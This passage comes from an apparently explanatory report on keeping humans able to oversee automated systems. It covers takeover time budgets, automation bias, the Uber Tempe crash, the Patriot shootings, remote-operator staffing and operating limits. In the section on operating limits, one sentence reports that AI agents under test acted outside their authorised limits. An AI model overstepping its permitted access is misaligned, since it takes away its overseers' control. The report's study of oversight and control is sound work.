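T > t_detect + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_machine

T is the time from the first sign of trouble that the operator could see or hear to the last moment when a change in the machine's behaviour would still prevent the harm. The terms on the right are the times the operator needs to notice the sign, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out, plus the time the machine needs to respond. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides the driver's part similarly, into perception, cognition, decision-making and response.

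The available time starts when a person could notice the problem, which may be well after the sensors have detected it. An alarm gives the operator more time by making the problem noticeable sooner. The available time ends before the collision, because the machine needs room to brake. Designers who have already allowed for the braking distance in T should include only the delay before braking begins in the last term, or they will count the braking twice.

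Suppose the police close the airspace above a road accident and alert the drone company. The drone is 1,200 metres from the closed area, flying at 15 metres a second, and must begin its turn 150 metres before the boundary. T is therefore (1,200 − 150) ÷ 15 = 70 seconds. In trials, the company's slowest operators needed 10 seconds to notice such a message, 12 to find the right drone and understand the problem, 5 to decide and 8 to draw a new route. The drone takes 2 seconds to receive the route and begin turning. The total is 37 seconds, which is less than T, so this function passes.

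Suppose the drone's camera shows an unmapped cable 40 metres ahead. If the drone brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop, which leaves 17.5 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for a stop command to arrive. An operator already looking at the right screen might take two seconds to press the stop button, and the link adds half a second, so even an excellent operator would stop the drone too late.

The designers could slow the drone to 5 metres a second. It would then stop in 2.5 metres, and T would rise to 7.5 seconds. That is enough for an operator who is watching, but not for one who is looking at another drone and needs ten seconds. The flight would also take three times as long.

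### Knowledge from outside the system

According to McDermid, the operator has to understand the system's limits, the consequences of acting, any ethical issues and the environment, since an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. This knowledge should come from outside the system, for example from training or a separate source of information. He gives the example of a judge using software that recommends prison sentences, who can compare a recommendation with case law, which doesn't depend on the software. He warns that without such a source, human control may be illusory, with the person "simply clicking ‘OK’".

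The drone can hover for three minutes, so its operator has plenty of time to decide. But if the screen shows only "landing spot clear, 96% confidence", the operator sees the same message whether the software is right or wrong.

A camera picture would let the operator see when the software had mistaken a paddling pool for a patio. It would help less if the drone had the wrong position and was hovering over the neighbour's garden, which may look just as suitable. A phone call to the customer could reveal that mistake. The designers therefore need to ask, for each way a function can fail, what information the operator would have that the failure had not affected.

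A company may keep an approval button even if the operator has no independent information, but the button then adds little safety. In that case, McDermid would require about as much assurance of the system as if it had to switch itself off.

### Skill

The operator must also be able to carry out the intervention well, and McDermid thinks this depends largely on how often they practise it. An operator who redraws routes every day can probably do it under pressure. The same operator may be less able to land a drone by hand in a crosswind, even with a licence to do so, if they have done it only twice, in a simulator.

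A new system can also require new skills and make old ones irrelevant, so experience with an earlier model is only partial evidence that an operator has the right skills. Designers should apply the skill test to the operators the company will have after a year of routine flights, because unused skills fade.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured these human response times most often in driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until a takeover request, usually a sound or a message, prompts the driver to resume control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from when the hazard becomes visible if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

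*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 values for takeover time had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each value is an average (or an estimate from a median) for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, so individual drivers must have varied more.

The longest average takeover time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, and Zhang and colleagues think they used some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. A long takeover time may therefore reflect caution rather than an inability to act sooner.

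Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, so their averages may understate how long someone would take to respond to a first request after months of uneventful driving. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests with a sound than to purely visual ones, although five or fewer studies made this comparison.

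Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system while a simulated car drove at 70 mph. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, during which the car would travel about 59 to 800 metres. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The upper end of the range depends on the slowest one or two participants, and a larger group would probably include someone slower.

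Takeover times on real roads are harder to compare. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers may well have been professional testers who were already watching the road. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, twenty people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco and could do other things while the automation was on. They too became faster with experience.

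Some cars leave the driver far less time than even the shortest average found by Zhang and colleagues. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their automation could not handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. An attentive driver might have noticed the drift before the request, but one who relied on the request would almost certainly have been too late.

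### Designing for the slowest drivers

According to the same study, 2.72 seconds is generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to take over safely. But this figure is an average, so many drivers need longer.

The table illustrates how many drivers would still take over too late with different time budgets. A time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. The table assumes that individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. Zhang and colleagues found that this shape fitted their averages better than a symmetrical bell curve. The last column assumes 10,000 cars that each make one request a day.

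| Time budget | Share of takeovers that come too late | Late takeovers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 40 in 100 | 4,000 |
| 7.7 seconds | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 11.3 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 15.4 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If designers allow only the average response time, the driver takes over too late four times in ten. How many of the slower responses they should allow for depends on how much harm a late takeover does. They also have to compare slow responses with short values of T, because a hazard may appear later than usual just when the driver is slow.

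The real tail is probably worse than the curve suggests, because a sleeping driver may not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages leave out participants who never reacted, and they warn that their data cannot show which time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases. No time budget is long enough for a driver who never responds, so the car also needs a way to reach safety by itself.

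A fast response can still be a poor one. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to take over by pushing a button on the steering wheel. A driver can push a button before understanding the traffic. Eriksson warns in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that giving drivers too little notice, such as seven seconds, could make them swerve or brake harshly when there is no emergency. Stanton, his co-author, wants designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

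For this reason, Liang and colleagues define a sufficient time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they reviewed recommend total budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies where they could calculate the buffer, it averages 6 seconds and the takeover time averages 2.65 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from about ten experiments with different speeds, tasks and criteria for a good takeover.

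*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes calculating the time budget separately for each takeover. In its simulator experiment, drivers took over in nine combinations of traffic and other activities. The method should suit most drivers better than a fixed budget, but it depends on predicting unusually slow responses. For example, if the software predicts that a driver will need three seconds and adds a six-second buffer, a driver who needs fourteen seconds will take over five seconds too late.

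Drivers may also take a very early request for a false alarm. The greater difficulty is that a car can give 25 seconds' warning at 70 mph only if it has information about the road 800 metres ahead. A map can provide this for a motorway exit, but sensors may not detect a broken-down lorry at that distance. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles would help drivers more than new designs for the request itself.

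### Levels and stages

Designers have standard ways to describe how a function divides between person and machine. The best known is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the simplified version that most people now use. Applied to the drone's choice of landing spot, it looks like this:

| Level | How the drone's landing spot is chosen |
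|---|---|
| 1 | The operator finds and chooses a spot without help |
| 2 | The software shows every possible spot |
| 3 | The software narrows the choice to a few |
| 4 | The software suggests one |
| 5 | The drone lands on the suggested spot if the operator approves |
| 6 | The drone lands there unless the operator vetoes it in time |
| 7 | The drone lands, and the software then informs the operator |
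| 8 | The drone lands, and the software informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The drone lands, and the software determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The drone lands, and the software ignores the operator |

The time test matters most at level 6, where the drone lands on a spot that nobody has checked if the operator is too slow. From level 7 upwards, the operator cannot prevent a bad landing because any information arrives afterwards.

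Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by distinguishing four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the landing, the drone might collect and analyse the pictures automatically, need the operator's approval for the decision, and then descend automatically. The operator's decision would then depend on two automated stages, so the operator needs information that has not passed through both.

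SAE's levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, describe a whole driving system. At level 0, the driver does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2, automation helps, but the driver remains responsible. At level 3, the car drives itself within its operating domain, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, no driver needs to take over within that domain, and at level 5, the car can drive itself in all conditions.

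A driver or regulator can tell from these levels who is supposed to be driving, but not whether that person has enough time to take over. A car that gives four seconds' warning and one that gives fifteen can both be level 3.

### What a level leaves out

Johnson and colleagues mainly object that a level describes how much the machine does alone and hides how the person and the machine depend on each other. In one of the original levels, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". This works only if the person is following events and can stop the machine, but the description doesn't include a stop function.

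They also doubt that the levels run neatly from less autonomy to more. At level 3, the drone's operator chooses between a few spots the software has selected. If the operator cannot find out which spots it rejected, the software has already made much of the choice, even though level 3 sounds like little autonomy. A machine's autonomy also depends on how broadly one defines its task. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition, were designed to complete its course without help, but not to carry out a broader task such as going out to buy groceries.

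Johnson and colleagues would list what the person and the machine depend on each other for at every step, instead of assigning a level. The person may need the machine's options, reasons and confidence, and the machine may need the person's preferences and approval. The list also includes help that is useful but not essential, such as a message that it has started to rain.

Defenders of the levels can reply that critics are attacking a use the scale was never meant for. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", not a whole vehicle or team. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". He also proposed, with Parasuraman and Wickens, judging a design by how well people perform with it rather than by its level alone.

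Johnson and colleagues agree that human performance matters, but object that designers then have to build one version after another to find out which level works. Their criticism is strongest when a complicated system is given a single level. For one function, a level is still a convenient shorthand for who must act before something happens, but it needs a list of dependencies beside it. At level 5, for example, the drone's operator needs a picture and the customer's number, and the drone needs an answer before its battery runs low.

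### A delivery drone, function by function

The table applies the procedure to the delivery drone. The times are invented for illustration, and the reasons assume that the operators have practised the actions the company expects of them.

| Function | Time available | Form chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around the depot | No fixed limit | Direct control by a technician beside the drone | The technician can see people near the rotors |
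| Deciding whether the weather allows a flight | 1 hour | Control in advance: a person decides before take-off | The forecast comes from outside the drone |
| Staying level in gusts | Under 0.1 seconds | Automation alone, within wind limits set in advance | No person can react in time |
| Avoiding unmapped cables | 1.2 seconds at full speed | Automatic braking, with a speed limit set in advance | Even an attentive operator needs 2.5 seconds |
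| Flying around newly closed airspace | 70 seconds | Supervisory control: the operator changes the route | The slowest operators need 37 seconds, and the police provide independent information |
| Choosing a landing spot | 3 minutes of hovering | Supervisory control with approval | The drone can wait, and the operator can phone the customer |
| Stopping the descent if someone walks underneath | About 1 second | Automatic stop and climb | The operator would usually be too late |
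| Choosing an emergency landing site when the battery is low | 4 minutes | Supervisory control with a 60-second veto | Waiting indefinitely for approval could end in a crash |
| Continuing after the link fails | No live intervention possible | A return route set in advance | The operator cannot reach the drone |

Each row assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. Suppose the police message arrives just as the operator begins a 40-second landing approval for another drone. If the operator finishes the approval first, the new route takes effect after 40 + 37 = 77 seconds, which is seven seconds too late. The company could let urgent messages interrupt an approval, since a hovering drone can wait, or it could give each operator fewer drones.

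## Keeping operators able to intervene

The drone company measured its operators' response times in trials, when they were fresh and knew something would happen. After a year of routine flights, the same people may take longer to notice a message, or approve a landing spot they would once have questioned. They would still have the authority and working equipment to intervene, but they would be less able to do so, and the company might not find out because routine flights don't test that ability.

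### Attention, trust and awareness

Supervisors spend much of their time waiting for something that seldom happens, and people are bad at this. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army laboratory report on air defence crews, cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people find it hard to stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which little happens. Designers have tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but people can write down a reading without thinking about what it means.

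An operator can also watch the right screen but trust it too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking, and it makes people less attentive to information that contradicts the output. It is partly a reasonable response to reliable equipment. If software is right 999 times in 1,000 and each check takes ten seconds, an operator who checks everything spends nearly three hours finding one error. Most people will start checking less, and nothing will go wrong for a long time. Researchers call the resulting lack of monitoring complacency.

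Supervisors also tend to lose situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Someone driving a van behind a lorry has seen it signal, knows that it is about to unload and expects to wait. A supervisor who turns to the van a minute later sees only a stationary lorry and has to work out the rest.

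Automation can make intervention harder by compensating for a fault until it no longer can. If a slow puncture pulls a van to the left, the steering software corrects to the right, and the van keeps going straight. The supervisor sees nothing unusual until the correction reaches its limit, and then has to deal with the puncture at its worst. Hawley and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wanted automatic systems to signal clearly that they were drifting towards failure.

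### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge argued that designers often automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks. They include taking over when the automation fails, when operators must handle an abnormal situation with skills that went unused while the automation was working.

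Monitoring has a similar problem. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, that person can hardly check each decision as it is made. At best, they can judge whether the results look plausible, which requires knowing how the process normally behaves. People learn much of this by running the process themselves. Hawley and colleagues report that Bainbridge suspected the automation of her time was "riding on the skills" of former manual operators. She also wondered where their successors would learn the job.

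Evidence of this kind of skill fade comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before and after the change, which is a short time for a skill to fade.

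Bainbridge's argument undermines any safety claim that relies on both a reliable machine and a reliable human backup, because the machine's reliability is one reason the operator gets worse at taking over. It doesn't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall, since a machine that fails rarely may prevent far more accidents than the operator's lost skill causes.

### More automation, worse recovery

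Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this trade-off by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over more of the stages from acquiring information to acting, or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, people performed better in routine operation and had less work, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

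The losses were greatest when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. For the delivery drone, this is the difference between software that marks the obstacles in each garden and software that recommends where to land. An operator who has to choose a spot must look at the garden, but one who receives a recommendation can accept it without looking closely.

Even so, recommending a landing spot can be the safest design. Suppose operators choosing by themselves make 20 dangerous choices in 10,000 landings, and software that only marks obstacles reduces this to five. Software that recommends a spot makes four dangerous recommendations, and the operators, who have stopped looking closely, catch only one, which leaves three dangerous landings. If the software made ten dangerous recommendations, perhaps after a snowfall, only marking obstacles would be safer. Most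 of the 18 experiments were laboratory simulations, in which failures come far more often than a company would tolerate, so we can't tell from them how large the losses are after months of uneventful work.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is an unusually well-documented case of an operator who stopped supervising an automated car. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructs the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera that faced the operator. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road at night, away from any crossing, as the car approached at 44 mph.

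| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself along the right-hand lane | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier movements at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alarm | Looking down |
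| About 1 | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The automation switches off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

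Uber's engineers had included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car gave her no alarm at that point, so she had to notice the danger unaided. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The operator was therefore the main protection against a known hazard.

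The operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Falling vigilance doesn't explain this well, because her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour after the car entered the public road, on the same street where it later hit Herzberg. The investigators also ruled out tiredness and drugs as factors in her behaviour.

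The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. The agency can't prove that 73 earlier trips caused it, since people also watch television at work for other reasons. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings and usually did so only after a complaint. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings, and Uber had given her an award for good performance.

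Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and removed the second employee so that it could run more cars. That left no one else to watch the road and, as the NTSB points out, no one whose presence reminded the driver of her role.

### The Patriot shootings

An attentive crew can also fail as a safeguard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Hawley and colleagues wrote for the Army two years later that Patriot had successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. They attributed what they called an unacceptable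 number of attacks on friendly aircraft to errors in classifying radar detections.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. According to the British military's board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little information from other units to check against their screen.

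The crew were watching and fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that the training had concentrated on generic threats instead of those they were likely to meet in Iraq, and had not taught them to identify false alarms. A crew that knew how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was might have questioned the label. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They were free to wait, but they had too little independent information to decide well, and if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

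*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) treats this as a general problem with air defence. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems and examined incidents involving four. They argue that as machines have taken over more tasks, operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They think an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets, where it is known to fail and what the situation outside is, and to be able to question the machine's choice. Hawley and his colleagues described much the same change in the operator's job, though they were not arguing for a treaty. Bode and Watts's report supports one on autonomous weapons, and its publishers worked with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, so readers might expect its assessment to be bleak.

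### How many machines per person

Supervision saves money only if each person looks after several machines, and this puts further strain on their attention. The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of the maximum number, called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a van drives for nine minutes between requests for help and the operator needs one minute to handle each request, one operator can handle 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 vans, a number called the fan-out. While the operator helps one van, the other nine are driving, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the tenth.

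This works only if the vans take turns. If requests come at random and some take longer than others, two or three vans will often need help at once. With the same averages and the usual assumptions of queueing theory, a request from one of the ten vans waits about two minutes on average, twice as long as the help takes. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a new scene. Adding 30 seconds for this to each interaction reduces the fan-out from ten to seven. Even with seven vans, the operator would be busy for the whole shift.

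In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same moment, and the participants had two minutes to deal with them all. They used three methods in turn: clicking points on the road, drawing a path with the mouse, and choosing from paths that the software suggested.

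With more simultaneous requests, participants left more of them unresolved and cars waited longer. Participants rated their workload at 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one request and 9.5 with four. The method also made a large difference. Drawing paths led to the most unresolved requests, especially with four cars, while choosing a suggested path was easiest and kept cars closest to the middle of their lanes. A company can therefore raise its fan-out by improving the screen, although operators who choose from the software's suggestions may become less likely to question them. The participants were young, new to the work and used a simulation with no network delay, so their scores can't show how many cars a trained operator could handle.

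Some control centres may need to divide the work of watching the fleet and helping individual vehicles. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) have a fleet manager watch all the vehicles and pass requests to remote operators, who each handle one vehicle at a time. They cite the view that one person can't do both jobs at once, because each requires a different picture of the situation. A fleet manager could also press a stop button, but Wolf, Krauss and colleagues are unsure whether someone watching a whole fleet would know enough about a single vehicle to do so well.

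### When requests have to wait

A company can estimate waiting times with a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. Suppose 100 vans make a total of 50 requests an hour, each request takes an average of 60 seconds, and two operators share the work. The requests take an average of 50 minutes of work an hour, so the load, a, measured in full-time operators, is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. Each operator is busy for an average of only 25 minutes an hour.

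With two operators, the share of requests that have to wait is a² ÷ (2 + a), or about 25 per cent. The mean wait over all requests is that share multiplied by 60 seconds and divided by (2 − a), or about 13 seconds. Most requests don't wait at all, but those that do take 51 seconds on average to reach an operator, and about one request in 13 waits for more than a minute. Remote help with these delays suits a van that has already stopped in a safe place, but it would come too late if a child were in the road.

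If requests quadruple to 200 an hour, handling them takes 3.3 operators, but there are still only two. They can finish 120 requests an hour, so the queue initially grows by 80 an hour. In a real fleet, the queue levels off when enough vans are stuck, because a stopped van makes no new requests. If each moving van makes two requests an hour, the queue levels off with about 40 of the 100 vans stopped in the street, each waiting roughly 20 minutes. Erlang's model doesn't account for this drop in requests, so its queue grows without limit.

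The wait grows to far more than four times its original length because the operators can never catch up. A company that monitors only its average waiting time may get no warning, since the average stays low until the load approaches the number of operators.

### Waymo and WeRide

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Its Chinese competitor WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from ten a year earlier, according to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), which took the figures from a newsletter's account of an investor call. The same article gives a figure of 20 for Pony AI, another Chinese company.

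These ratios are less comparable than they look. WeRide's ratio in Saudi Arabia is only three vehicles per operator, so a company's overall figure can hide large differences between places. Waymo's figure of 43 is its whole fleet divided by the staff on duty, although some of the vehicles will be charging or parked. Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio as a measure of the technology's maturity, but warns that the companies' services probably differ in many other ways. A high ratio could also mean that a company lets its vehicles wait longer for help.

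Larger teams also respond faster at the same ratio of vehicles to operators. In the earlier example, two operators with 100 vans had a mean wait of 13 seconds. One operator with 50 vans would have a mean wait of 43 seconds, because nobody else could take a request while the operator was busy. Waymo's team of 70 assistants has a large advantage. If every request took a minute, they could in theory handle 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles. Outsiders can't tell how close they come to that limit because Waymo, like the other companies that answered Senator Markey, has not disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help.

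### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had too few staff when a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Its cars stopped at junctions, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service there.

Waymo said publicly a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but that cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go on. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of the crossings must have gone reasonably well. But the requests came in a burst, the assistants fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

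Erlang's formula assumes that requests are independent, as when one van meets a fallen branch and another a confusing sign. In the blackout, a single cause produced requests from many cars at once. Floods, large public events and faulty software updates could have the same effect. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days, or even on their busiest hour, will be unprepared for this.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It said it would now give its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests without adding staff. It also transfers a decision from a person to the car, so it requires evidence that the car makes that decision well.

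### Remedies and their evidence

The obvious response to the half-hour limit on vigilance is to shorten each spell of monitoring. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one after two and a half. Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, which also suggests that long sessions do harm, though it doesn't prove that a break would have restored their attention. Breaks alone aren't enough, since the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone within minutes of setting out.

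Operators can keep more of their skill and awareness if the automation hands tasks back from time to time. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) in which changing the division of work during the task led to better performance than a fixed division. Hawley and colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions for skills that operators no longer use at all, but instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of.

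Practice with known failures seems to help. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's advice more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only been warned about them. Even with this training, some people still followed wrong advice. Participants took the test soon after training, so the results don't show how often operators would need to repeat it. This kind of training is still a sensible priority, because the Patriot crews lacked practice with false alarms.

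An independent source of information can alert operators to errors the main system has missed. Volvo had fitted Uber's car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, when she was still looking down, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track, where the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. Uber later found a way to keep Volvo's system on while its own software was driving.

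Cameras that monitor attention could have caught the operator's behaviour on earlier shifts if anyone had looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring and restored the second employee, and the NTSB concluded that this began to address the problem. Its report does not measure how much operators' attention improved. A camera also can't detect misplaced trust. A recording of the Patriot crew would presumably have shown them looking where they should.

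Calling in one spare operator, for a total of three, would still leave too few to handle 200 requests an hour from the 100 vans. With four operators, the mean wait would be about a minute, and with five it would return to 12 seconds. If the three extra operators took 15 minutes to reach their desks, about 15 vans would already be stuck when they arrived.

Keeping all five on duty would avoid that delay, but on an ordinary day each would have only ten minutes' work an hour, and people with so little to do are the most likely to stop paying attention. The company could instead have two operators take requests and give the other three work they can drop at once, such as reviewing old requests or practising in the simulator.

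## Control set in advance: operating limits, automatic stops and safe fallback states

When a hazard leaves about a second to respond, as with the unmapped cable in front of the delivery drone, extra operators can't help, so people have to decide beforehand what the machine may do and how it should react when something goes wrong. They can limit where, when and how it operates, or add an automatic stop that shuts it down when it crosses a boundary. If stopping on the spot would be dangerous, the machine has to keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. This fallback is the hardest of the three to get right, because the machine may already be faulty when the fallback begins.

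### Operating limits

Designers can limit a machine's area, hours, speed, targets or permissions. A van might run only on mapped streets, between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., at up to 30 km/h. A ship's defensive weapon might fire only at missiles. A software agent might be able to read a company's accounts but have no password for making payments.

Some limits work even if the machine's software goes wrong. If the van's motor can't drive it faster than 30 km/h, a software error won't make it exceed that speed on a level road. A geofence is weaker, because it works only if the van's position is measured correctly and the software responds to it. Similarly, withholding a password from an agent limits it more tightly than providing the password with an instruction not to use it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents under test acted outside their authorised limits.

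International rules require some landmines to have a built-in time limit. Under a 1996 amendment to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery must destroy or deactivate themselves. Nobody has to find the mines or send them a signal. The amendment allows no more than 10 per cent of the mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

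Ships have more complicated limits. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code distinguishes the operating domain of each system on board from the "operational envelope" of the whole ship. The envelope includes the area, radio coverage, traffic, weather and the division of tasks between people and software. A traffic limit might cap the number of ships within six nautical miles. If fog puts a camera system outside its domain, the ship is in a "degraded state", but it can stay within its envelope if its radar is good enough to navigate by.

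To rely on a limit, people need evidence that the machine is safe within it and can detect when it is about to cross it. A van can detect frost with a thermometer, but no sensor measures how confusing a junction is. The designers may not know where the limit should be. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that an autonomous system's ability to adapt has limits whether or not anyone knows them in advance. Conditions that are safe separately, such as rain and low sun, can also be dangerous together. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and few test programmes will cover them all.

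### Automatic stops

McDermid's University of York post gives stock exchanges as an example of an "automated off switch", where computers suspend trading in certain shares if values leave a defined range. Such a stop has to detect the problem reliably and act before the problem does harm. The shutdown itself also has to be safe, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if an index of leading shares moved by 5 per cent, and ended trading for the day at 7 per cent. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. The regulator said the index had been drawn towards the threshold because some investors sold early to avoid being trapped by a halt. The computers detected every crossing correctly, but the prospect of a halt probably made crossings more likely.

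Automatic stops can also happen too often. Suppose each of 1,000 vans checks ten times a second, for ten hours a day, whether it is still on an approved street. The fleet makes 360 million checks a day. If one in a million wrongly indicates that a van has left the approved area, the fleet makes 360 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in front of other vehicles.

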